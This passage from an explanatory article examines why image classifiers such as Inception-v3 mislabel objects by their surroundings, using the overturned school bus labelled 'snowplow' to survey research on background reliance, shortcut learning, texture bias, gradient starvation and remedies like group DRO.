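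A fairly simple experiment could. It would show the same bus in the same light under four conditions, upright or overturned, and on a snowy road or a bare one. The examples in the paper's opening figure only loosely fill three of the four cells:

| | No snow | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | "School bus", 1.0 (render, plain background) | No example |
| Overturned or otherwise oddly posed | "Garbage truck", 0.99; "punching bag", 1.0 (renders, plain background) | "Snowplow", 0.92 (photograph) |

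These pictures differ in too many other ways to serve as the experiment. The snowy one is a photograph of a different bus, while the others are renders.

A proper version should record more than the winning label. One useful quantity is the lead of "snowplow" over "school bus", the difference between their logits:

$$D = z_{\text{snowplow}} - z_{\text{school bus}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{snowplow}}}{p_{\text{school bus}}}$$

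For the photograph, "snowplow" had a probability of 0.92, so "school bus" had at most 0.08 and $D$ was at least $\ln(0.92/0.08)$, or about 2.4. The invented values below show three ways to reach a lead of 2.5.

| Condition | Only pose matters | Only snow matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, bare road | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Upright, snowy road | −4 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Overturned, bare road | 2.5 | −4 | −0.5 |
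| Overturned, snowy road | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the last column, snow adds 3 and overturning the bus adds 3.5. Neither alone puts "snowplow" ahead, but together they do, so it would be a mistake to single out either as the real cause. The effects might also not be additive, for instance if snow mattered only once the bus was hard to recognise. Comparing the four conditions would show this too.

The two logits are also worth recording separately, since $D$ alone can't show whether "school bus" fell or "snowplow" rose. If overturning the bus lowered the "school bus" logit and snow raised the "snowplow" logit, Alcorn and colleagues' diagnosis would explain why the network missed the right answer, and Marcus's would explain why it gave this particular wrong one. I would guess that something like this happened.

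The experiment would need many buses and roads, since a result from one set of four pictures could be a fluke. Snow also brightens a scene and can hide the wheels, so it would help to include a pale surface that isn't snow, such as a salt flat. If the researchers pasted a cut-out bus onto different roads, they would need to check that the pasting itself didn't impair classification. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), which changes only the background behind each object, includes such a check by pasting objects back into their own surroundings.

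No published study appears to have run this exact test. The closest is probably *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), in which Abbas and Deny rotated 17 3-D objects, including a fire engine and a garbage truck but no school bus, against two natural backgrounds and a grey one. Of the 38 networks they tested, only the best improved when the natural backgrounds were removed. Weaker networks got worse when only the background was rotated, which suggests that upright scenery had been helping them somewhat. So the effect of the background on how well a network recognizes an oddly posed object seems to depend on the network. But Abbas and Deny chose natural backgrounds that suited each object, so their results can't show whether a misleading background, like snow behind a bus, would lead a network to the wrong label.

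There is some evidence that a classifier can label an object by its surroundings. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a tool that lets researchers vary an object's pose, background and other conditions separately or together. They rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments, and ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, sometimes named things that weren't there. Its second most common label was "birdhouse" for the mug at a pond and "traffic light" for the mug on a sidewalk. Both labels fit the place better than the object, much as "snowplow" fits a snowy road. But these results combine many camera positions, so they don't show whether an awkward view made the classifier more likely to rely on the background.

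Leclerc and colleagues tested background and size together. ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but failed when the enlarged orange appeared in one sunlit mountain scene. Testing background and size separately would not have revealed this. Their 16 objects were mostly household items, fruit and sports equipment, with no vehicles, but the same tool could be used for the bus experiment, with a 3-D school bus and a few snowy and bare roads.

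## What happens when an object is separated from its usual surroundings

Researchers have put many objects besides the overturned bus in new surroundings, mostly by cutting the objects out of photographs and pasting them elsewhere. These experiments show when and how often new surroundings change a classifier's label.

### The first experiments

The simplest test is to remove the object and check whether a network can still identify it from the rest of the picture. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained some networks on the objects in photographs and others on the backgrounds alone. The networks beat people by a large margin when only the background was visible, but people did better than the networks when only the object was visible. Surroundings therefore carry information about the label that a network can learn. The experiment doesn't show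 whether a network trained on whole photographs uses that information, because the background networks had nothing else to learn from.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with photographs of cows. A commercial labelling service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

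A few examples of cows are only anecdotal evidence, so the team turned to camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer composes the scene. The team used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3, the network that mislabelled the bus, on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten and on images from nine cameras not used in training.

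| Pictures | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The background does not fully explain why the error more than doubled at new cameras. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on cropped pictures, the error still more than doubled, although the gap between familiar and new cameras shrank from 22 percentage points to 11. A rectangular crop keeps a little background, and a new place also brings different lighting and camera angles. In one failure, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84, which fits Alcorn and colleagues' diagnosis better than Marcus's. More pictures of the same places hardly helped, since doubling the training images from each camera raised accuracy on cropped pictures from new cameras only from 83.0% to 83.4%. *WildIng*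 (2026) uses the same data, along with pictures from the Serengeti, to test its model, which is meant to work across regions.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph into various parts of a living room scene and ran an object detector on the resulting images. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant "chair". The detector also stopped finding a cup and a book in the room, and it changed the label of a chair to "couch".

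To measure these side effects, the team moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps. By a fairly loose standard, the pasted object disrupted the detection of something else in 20.6% of positions. Much of this happened simply because the pasted object blocked other objects from view. In positions where it covered none of the original detections, the figure was 4.5%.

The most informative example may be a partly visible cat that another detector, YOLOv3, labelled "zebra". Blanking out everything outside the cat's bounding box left the label unchanged. Also blanking out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat changed the label to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The cat's own pixels stayed the same throughout, so the label changed because of pixels outside the cat, though this is only one picture.

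### Measuring the effect of a swapped background

A pasted elephant has abrupt edges that natural photographs lack, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that these may cause some of the failures. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, found a way to separate damage from pasting from the effect of the new background. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as "bird", "insect" and "vehicle", cut out the objects and pasted each onto two kinds of background. One came from another picture of the same class, the other from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Their score is the difference in accuracy:

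$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the damage should largely cancel out when they are compared. The results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet show why this comparison matters.

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

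Accuracy falls by 19.9 points from the first row to the last, but 13.9 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class. The remaining 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points are the background gap, which measures the effect of the wrong background and amounts to about 60 extra mistakes in 1,000 pictures.

The true effect could be somewhat larger. "Vehicle" covers 42 ImageNet classes, so a background from the same class can still be an odd place for a particular vehicle, which may account for some of the 13.9 points. The broad classes also leave out errors like the one Marcus wrote about, since "snowplow" would have counted as correct for the overturned school bus because both are vehicles.

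The accuracy gap ranged from 6 to about 14 percentage points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points across five trained directly on the nine classes. The second group had trained on whole photographs and could in principle have learned to ignore the background. Yet these networks correctly labelled 42% to 46% of pictures that showed only background, compared with 12% to 21% for the ImageNet networks and 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer categories or more training data explained the difference between the two groups, and neither explained much of it.

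Background-only pictures can still contain a clue about the object. The researchers filled each hole with strips of the surrounding scene, but the size of the patch suggests the size of the missing object. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on these pictures, apparently by using this clue.

The paper's largest figure, 87.5%, is a worst case. It is the share of objects for which at least one background in the collection led a network trained on the nine classes to predict the background's class. Even the most effective insect background did this for only 52% of the other objects, so the 87.5% depends on choosing the worst of many backgrounds for each object. It is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene causes a mistake, and it has no control using same-class backgrounds to account for errors caused by pasting itself.

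The team also trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. On test pictures with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of network trained on ordinary photographs. When shown only a background, it scored about 15%, barely above chance. It lost some accuracy on unaltered photographs. These results are evidence against the strongest reading of Marcus's claim, that networks can't separate an object from what accompanies it. But the researchers had to break the link between object and background themselves, and the network had learned only that backgrounds didn't help predict labels in its training set.

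Better classifiers make more use of backgrounds and also cope better without them. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs in *Time for a Background Check!*. When a white patch covered the object, ResNet-18 still chose the correct label from 1,000 options for 0.89% of the photographs, and a much stronger network, ResNext101-32x48d, did so for 5.88%. When the team kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture, the stronger networks lost less accuracy. These results are compatible because a network that extracts more from every part of a picture can do better with the object or the background alone. The 5.88% may be a little high because ImageNet's annotations miss some objects. If one ant in a group had no box around it, it would stay visible and a strong network could recognise it.

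### What makes the background matter more

A misleading background reduces a classifier's accuracy much more when the object is small. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built a dataset called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to measure this. They cut out each object along its bounding box and filled the hole with a generative program. They then resized the object and pasted it either back into its own scene or into a random one. The figures below are for ConvNext-Base, the strongest network they tested, with the object in the centre.

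| Object's share of the image | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.62% | 20.15% | 39.47 points |
| 9/64 | 74.42% | 50.81% | 23.61 points |
| 1/4 | 79.82% | 67.43% | 12.39 points |

Position mattered less. Moving the object to the top right corner lowered accuracy on both kinds of background, but it didn't consistently widen the difference in accuracy between them. With the object in the corner, that difference was 35 points for the smallest objects and 16 for the largest. These numbers suggest that off-centre objects are harder to recognise, but they are only weak evidence that the network relies more on the background when the object is off-centre.

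The comparison is also less controlled than Xiao and colleagues' same-class swap, because a rectangular cut-out includes some of the original scene. The cut-out should blend better with its own background than with a random one, so sharper edges may explain part of the difference.

Some scenes are much more misleading than others. Fatima and colleagues removed the objects from images and looked for classes that the network could still name. These included bobsled, volleyball and snorkel. The researchers then used those scenes as backgrounds for objects from ten other classes, mostly dog breeds. For objects filling a quarter of the image, accuracy fell from 83.2% on their own backgrounds to 45.4% on the new ones, a drop three times as large as the one with random backgrounds. Bobsled's presence on the list suggests that an icy track can be enough for the network to assign a label, much as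 Marcus supposed snow could be.

ImageNet's objects fill about half the picture on average, so these networks got little training on small ones. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures of every kind cut the difference for the smallest centred objects from roughly 30 points to 8.

Hard ImageNet, an earlier collection, instead left its photographs unaltered. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi assembled it in 2022 from 15 ImageNet classes with strong background cues, where the objects tend to be small and off-centre. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) tested a ConvNeXt network on these photographs, first whole and then cropped to the object that a detector picked out. Cropping lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 76.4%, whereas it made almost no difference on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But the detector often picked the wrong thing. When the researchers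 told it which class to look for, the methods that used crops did slightly better than the one that used the whole picture. The surroundings therefore seem to make up for some of the difficulty of finding the object in these photographs.

The type of object matters too, and researchers can measure this without pasting anything. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise either to the object or to everything around it. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ is accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ is accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ is their average, then

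$$\text{relative foreground sensitivity} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, which makes scores comparable between networks that tolerate noise well and those that don't. Suppose accuracy is 0.8 with a noisy background and 0.6 with a noisy object. The average is 0.7, and the score is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. A negative score would mean that noise in the background lowered accuracy more than noise in the object.

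On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise around it, which suggests that they didn't rely mainly on the background. For ships and birds, however, noise around the object often did more damage. Training also mattered. Moayeri and colleagues were surprised to find the lowest scores for relative sensitivity to the object in adversarially robust ResNets, which are trained to keep the same label when someone makes small changes to an image designed to cause errors. Protection against such changes evidently doesn't guarantee that a network relies on the object.

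Accuracy also depends on how unrelated the object and background are. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) made 953,862 composites of cut-out objects on 260 backgrounds, including roads and snowy scenes, from which they had removed the original object. They ranked each pairing by how much the new object's class differed from the original's, counting two classes as similar if ten existing classifiers had learned similar final-layer weights for them. Accuracy fell as this difference grew in all 35 models tested, including Inception-v3. On average, it was 14.5 points lower for the most different pairings than for the most similar, and 9.9 points lower after the researchers adjusted for size, position and the general difficulty of each background and cut-out.

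Accuracy usually fell as the object and background became less related, but with some backgrounds it rose. This happened more often with human settings, while nature scenes mostly lowered accuracy. A school bus on a snowplow's road is probably a close pairing by this measure, because both are large road vehicles. If so, the average trend predicts a relatively small loss of accuracy for the bus, although the close pairing also makes "snowplow" a plausible wrong answer.

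### When relying on surroundings is reasonable

Snow can help identify a half-hidden snowplow, and Janouskova and colleagues object to treating every link between an object and its background as a defect. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) notes that people recognise objects faster and more accurately in familiar settings. Even Xiao and colleagues concede that the background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted.

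Probability theory gives a standard for how much the surroundings should count. Let $o$ be how the vehicle looks and $c$ its surroundings. If a vehicle of a given class looks the same wherever it is, then

$$\frac{P(\text{snowplow}\mid o,c)}{P(\text{bus}\mid o,c)} = \frac{P(o\mid\text{snowplow})}{P(o\mid\text{bus})} \times \frac{P(\text{snowplow}\mid c)}{P(\text{bus}\mid c)}$$

Suppose a snowy road makes a snowplow 20 times as likely as a school bus, and the picture shows a blurred yellow shape that is twice as probable for a bus as for a snowplow. The odds are then 20 / 2, or 10 to 1 in favour of "snowplow", which is the sensible guess. Now suppose the picture is sharp and shows a long row of windows and no plow, an appearance 10,000 times as probable for a bus. The odds become 20 / 10,000, or 500 to 1 in favour of "school bus". The snow contributes the same factor of 20 in both cases. Taking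 logarithms turns this multiplication into the addition that a classifier's last layer performs, so a positive weight on snow isn't a fault in itself.

The error occurs when a classifier lets surroundings override clear evidence of the object. It may give the surroundings too much weight. ImageNet has about as many pictures of snowplows as of school buses, and presumably far more of the snowplow pictures contain snow. On a real winter road just before school starts, buses may well outnumber plows, so odds learned from ImageNet would be wrong there. The classifier may also miss plainly visible evidence, for instance because the object is in an unfamiliar pose.

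Cropping can reveal cases where an object's surroundings hurt classification. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, Janouskova and colleagues raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 10.4% to 30.0% by showing it only the object. For at least 19.6% of these photographs, then, the network classified the object correctly in the crop but not in the full scene. Cropping also enlarges the object, which could account for some of the gain. But a plain crop to the centre of the picture raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, so finding the object clearly mattered.

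With fungi, however, training and testing on crops lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%. Many species grow in particular habitats, and cropping removes that evidence, although the detector also had more trouble locating fungi. Janouskova and colleagues therefore used the crop's label when its confidence was high enough and the whole picture's label otherwise. This was slightly more accurate than using the whole picture alone for both fungi and ordinary ImageNet photographs, and it kept most of the gain on ImageNet-A.

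Bersch and colleagues looked for cases where ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches and combines them into one answer, overrode evidence for the correct object. In some of its errors, many patches supported the correct class. That class was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. The researchers wrote a rule that could switch the answer to the second-ranked class when the patches supporting it were close together. On 75,000 composites, the rule corrected 4,277 such errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, though they had tuned it on the same pictures.

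In those cases, the network detected evidence of the object but still misclassified it. But as backgrounds became less related to the object, most of the additional errors were of another kind, in which few patches pointed to the object at all. The overturned bus could belong to either group. A person can see that it is a bus, but its position may have weakened the features that Inception-v3 uses to recognise buses, leaving little evidence for the snow to override.

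## Why training rewards features that merely co-occur

Snow could have influenced the label without anything going wrong in training. Engineers train a classifier to lower a single number, the loss, and a network that uses snow can lower it further than one that doesn't.

### The average loss

That number is the penalty $-\ln p$ for the correct label, averaged over all the training photographs. Researchers usually call the penalty the loss. For $n$ photographs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make this average small:

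$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Like the sum that produces a logit, this formula treats the plow and the road alike.

To see how much a feature is worth, suppose a network could observe only one thing about each photograph, such as whether it contains snow. Its best strategy would be to give each label the probability with which that label occurs among photographs of that sort. Its average loss would then be the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid F)$, which measures the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains after observing the feature $F$. Without the feature the loss would be $H(Y)$, so the feature saves

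$$H(Y) - H(Y \mid F)$$

This difference is the mutual information between the feature and the label. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent. So any feature that predicts the label can lower the loss, unless it adds nothing to what the network already uses. The feature could be a plow, a snowy road or a pattern too faint for people to see.

In an invented example, half of a set of photographs show snowplows and half show other vehicles. Snow appears in 90% of the snowplow photographs and 5% of the others. A plow is visible in 70% of the snowplow photographs, because some show the truck from behind, and in 0.5% of the others. Within each class, snow and a visible plow occur independently.

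| Features the network can use | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.69 |
| Visible plow | 0.37 |
| Snow | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.15 |

Snow alone is more useful than the plow alone, because the plow is often out of view. A network that already made perfect use of the plow could still more than halve its loss by also using snow.

Suppose that snow and a visible plow appear in every snowplow photograph and in no others. The rules "a snowplow has a plow" and "a snowplow has snow around it" would give the same answer for every photograph, and so would many mixtures of the two. No number of such photographs could show which feature the word "snowplow" refers to. A person who knew the word only from those photographs would have the same problem.

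### What ideal weights would do with the bus

The invented frequencies also show how a classifier with the best possible weights would label a snowy picture with no visible plow. Each observation adds the logarithm of a ratio, its frequency among snowplow photographs divided by its frequency among the others:

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05} = 2.89 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.30}{0.995} = -1.20$$

The two classes are equally common, so their base rates add nothing to the total. The total is 2.89 − 1.20 = 1.69, which makes the probability of "snowplow" $1/(1+e^{-1.69})$, or about 84%. Without snow, the first term becomes $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$, and the probability falls to about 3%.

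Evidence of a bus enters the sum in the same way. A long row of windows and other details that together are 1,000 times as common among the other vehicles as among snowplows subtract $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ from the sum.

| Picture | Snow term | Plow term | Bus term | Total | Probability of "snowplow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, no plow | 2.89 | −1.20 | 0 | 1.69 | 84% |
| No snow, no plow | −2.25 | −1.20 | 0 | −3.45 | 3% |
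| No snow, plow | −2.25 | 4.94 | 0 | 2.69 | 94% |
| Snow, no plow, clear bus | 2.89 | −1.20 | −6.91 | −5.22 | 0.5% |
| Snow, no plow, faint bus | 2.89 | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.59 | 64% |

The third row is Marcus's snowplow in July, which the classifier labels correctly. A visible plow is stronger evidence of a snowplow than snow is. But a missing plow is only weak evidence against one, because 30% of real snowplow photographs don't show the plow. Marcus found it revealing that snow could make up for a missing plow. With these frequencies, snow would do so even in a classifier that had drawn the correct conclusions from its training photographs.

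In the last row, the bus details are only three times as common among the other vehicles, perhaps because an unfamiliar pose has hidden or distorted most of them. The wrong label wins here, but it would lose if the ratio were above about 5.4.

The true frequencies in ImageNet may be quite different, and the real network had 1,000 classes to choose from. The 84% is close to the real score of 0.92 only by coincidence. The example also assumes the classifier makes the best possible use of every feature, and real networks often don't.

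### Which predictive features a network picks up

Many rules can fit the same training photographs almost equally well, and networks tend to learn some kinds of rule rather than others. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position.

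At least three rules fitted those training pictures: the outline of the shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from the pictures which rule the researchers intended. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change. The network's design partly determined which rule it learned. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns at every position in an image, could not have used position as a shortcut here.

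They suggest that networks learn whichever solution is easiest, much as English speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". But this explanation is circular if the only evidence that a solution is easy is that a network learned it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity independently of what networks do. A feature is simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. For example, one cut-off would be enough if every snowplow photograph had more white pixels than any other photograph, but two would be needed if the snowplow photographs had either very few or very many and the rest fell in between.

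Shah and colleagues then made pictures by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Four kinds of network, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the photographs so that they no longer matched the labels, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to chance. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

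The average loss can't explain this by itself, since it didn't favour the digits over the photographs. In another of their experiments, networks could use a simple feature that gave 95% accuracy or any of several complex ones that each gave 100%. The networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. They scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of learning one of the complex features.

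These data were artificial, chosen because it is hard to define a feature in an ordinary photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note this weakness in the earlier work and give a rigorous definition of simplicity bias, with proofs, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. The claim that spurious features in real photographs are simple is still a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues say. It is reasonable for snow, which is a large pale area, whereas a plow blade's outline changes with every viewpoint.

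The preference for one feature isn't always so complete. In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) trained a small network on black silhouettes of digits over photographic backgrounds. Each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to identify the digit during training. When Hidayat then swapped the sets between digits, a network trained with only one or two backgrounds per digit followed the background nearly every time. With four backgrounds per digit, it named the digit correctly in 37.5% of the pictures, with eight in 71.3%, and with 32 or more in over 91%. The network relied more on the digit as the backgrounds became harder to learn.

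Two larger networks reached only 13.0% and 26.6% with eight backgrounds, perhaps because they could memorise more of them. Snowy roads look similar across photographs, so snow is probably nearer the easy end of this range. But the thesis used tiny synthetic pictures, and Hidayat does not claim that the results apply to real ones.

### How one feature can crowd out another

Part of the reason lies in how gradient descent works. When class $k$ is the correct label and has probability $p$, the loss changes with the final-layer weight $w_{kj}$ on feature $h_j$ at the rate

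$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial w_{kj}} = -(1-p)\,h_j$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Suppose learning to use snow has already raised the probability of "snowplow" for a typical training photograph from 0.5 to 0.95. The size of the gradient for the weight on a plow feature has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 per unit of the feature. Photographs of snowplows on dry roads would still produce large gradients, but they make up only one in ten snowplow photographs in the invented dataset.

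*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect and showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues defined it more exactly in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the network's *final* response to the second. They proved that this happens when a network learns two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. The proof covers two-way classification by very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training. A "feature" in the proof is a mathematical direction and need not be anything as recognisable as a plow.

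Animals sometimes do something similar, which psychologists call blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it may fail to learn that a second signal predicts food equally well.

Pezeshki and colleagues borrow the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can score perfectly on the book by following the arrows, and training then does nothing to make it learn chess. For them, learning the arrows is a problem only because the network fails to learn the game too, even though the book contains enough to teach it. By that standard, a network can rely on snow if it also learns what plows and buses look like.

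### Texture, or small pieces of shape

The best-known evidence that networks favour some predictive features over others concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs), and counted the answers that matched the shape or the texture.

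| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The team then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. It classified images by shape 81% of the time, so the network's design had not forced it to use texture.

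Ordinary ImageNet training apparently requires little more than recognizing small local patterns. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show how the parts of an object fit together, included the correct label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet test photographs. On the repainted photographs, a network of this kind did so for 10.0%.

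An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so texture is usually what machine learning calls a core feature. Networks' preference for texture shows that they can score well without learning an object's overall shape, which is a different fault from mistaking scenery for the object.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened the claim about texture itself by raising three objections to the experiment with mixed pictures. The "textures" also carried colour and pieces of shape. They filled the background as well as the object, so they took up more of the picture. And people answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

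*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for the objection about backgrounds. Removing texture from the background but not the object raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a test of how well networks classify pictures when visual information is disrupted or removed. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares, using nine squares to disturb the overall shape and 36 to disturb local shape as well. They also smoothed away surface detail or removed the colour. The table shows what share of their original accuracy 20 people and two versions of ResNet-50 kept.

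| Suppressed feature | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

Local shape mattered most in every case, and much more for the network with basic training. The texture row is weaker evidence than it looks because, by the team's own measure, smoothing left roughly half of the texture in place. Shuffling squares also creates false edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Most of the test pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the highest confidence.

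Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built another test, with separate pictures that show only a shape or only a texture. On a scale from 0 to 1, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new pictures and 0.77 on the old ones. The two tests aren't quite equivalent, because the new one measures how well a network can use each cue alone, and a network could be good at both and still favour one when they conflict. But Kim and colleagues also found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, choosing from all their classes, gave the shape's label for only 4% of the old pictures and the texture's for 21%. When the researchers restricted the choice to the old test's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. About half of the answers still matched neither, and a percentage that compares only shape and texture answers leaves those out.

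There is better evidence that image classifiers depend on small local patterns, at least after basic training, than that they have a strong general bias towards texture, which now looks doubtful. Dependence on local patterns fits the mistake with the overturned bus fairly well, since the patterns learned from upright buses would all be on their side or upside down.

### Remedies as tests of the cause

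If networks rely on scenery because training minimizes the average loss, changing what training averages over should make them rely on it less. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with a dataset called Waterbirds, made by pasting birds onto photographs of water or land, mostly matching each bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, so a network that misclassified all 56 would add only 1.2 percentage points to its overall training error.

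Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), sorts the pictures into groups by bird and background. It then minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In practice this shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. The table compares ResNet-50 networks on new pictures.

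| Settings | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Training stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, both methods labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. The loss was close to zero in every group, so the two objectives hardly differed. The ordinary network had probably memorised many exceptions without learning from them how to recognise such birds in new pictures.

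The other settings made memorising harder, and the two objectives then gave clearly different results. Under the strong penalty, the ordinary network classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly, even in training, while the group DRO network classified 97.5% correctly. Both networks were of the same type and were trained on the same pictures, so this is good evidence that the average loss is part of the cause. However, group DRO requires someone to know in advance that the background matters and to label it in every training picture.

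Invariant risk minimisation needs only photographs sorted into environments, like the highway department's and the ski resort's albums. Pezeshki and colleagues compared it with other methods on coloured digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour was a better guide in training, where it agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, but it agreed only 10% of the time in the test.

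| Method | Accuracy on the test digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation worked here because the link between colour and label differed between the two environments. If snow accompanied snowplows equally often in both albums, the method would be as likely to keep snow as a feature as the plow. Pezeshki and colleagues also warn that researchers had tuned every method's settings using the test environment, which nobody can do when the future conditions are unknown. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi cite broad comparisons in which methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features often improved on ordinary training only slightly or inconsistently.

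Pezeshki and colleagues derived a remedy, spectral decoupling, from their theory. It penalises large logits, which keeps a network from becoming so confident in one feature that it stops learning the others. It does not require training data divided into environments. On blank pictures containing only the misleading colour, the network trained with spectral decoupling scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, so it had learned the colour too. When a digit was present, its shape usually outweighed the colour. The network trained by invariant risk minimisation scored 49.6% on the blank pictures, which suggests that it had ignored colour.

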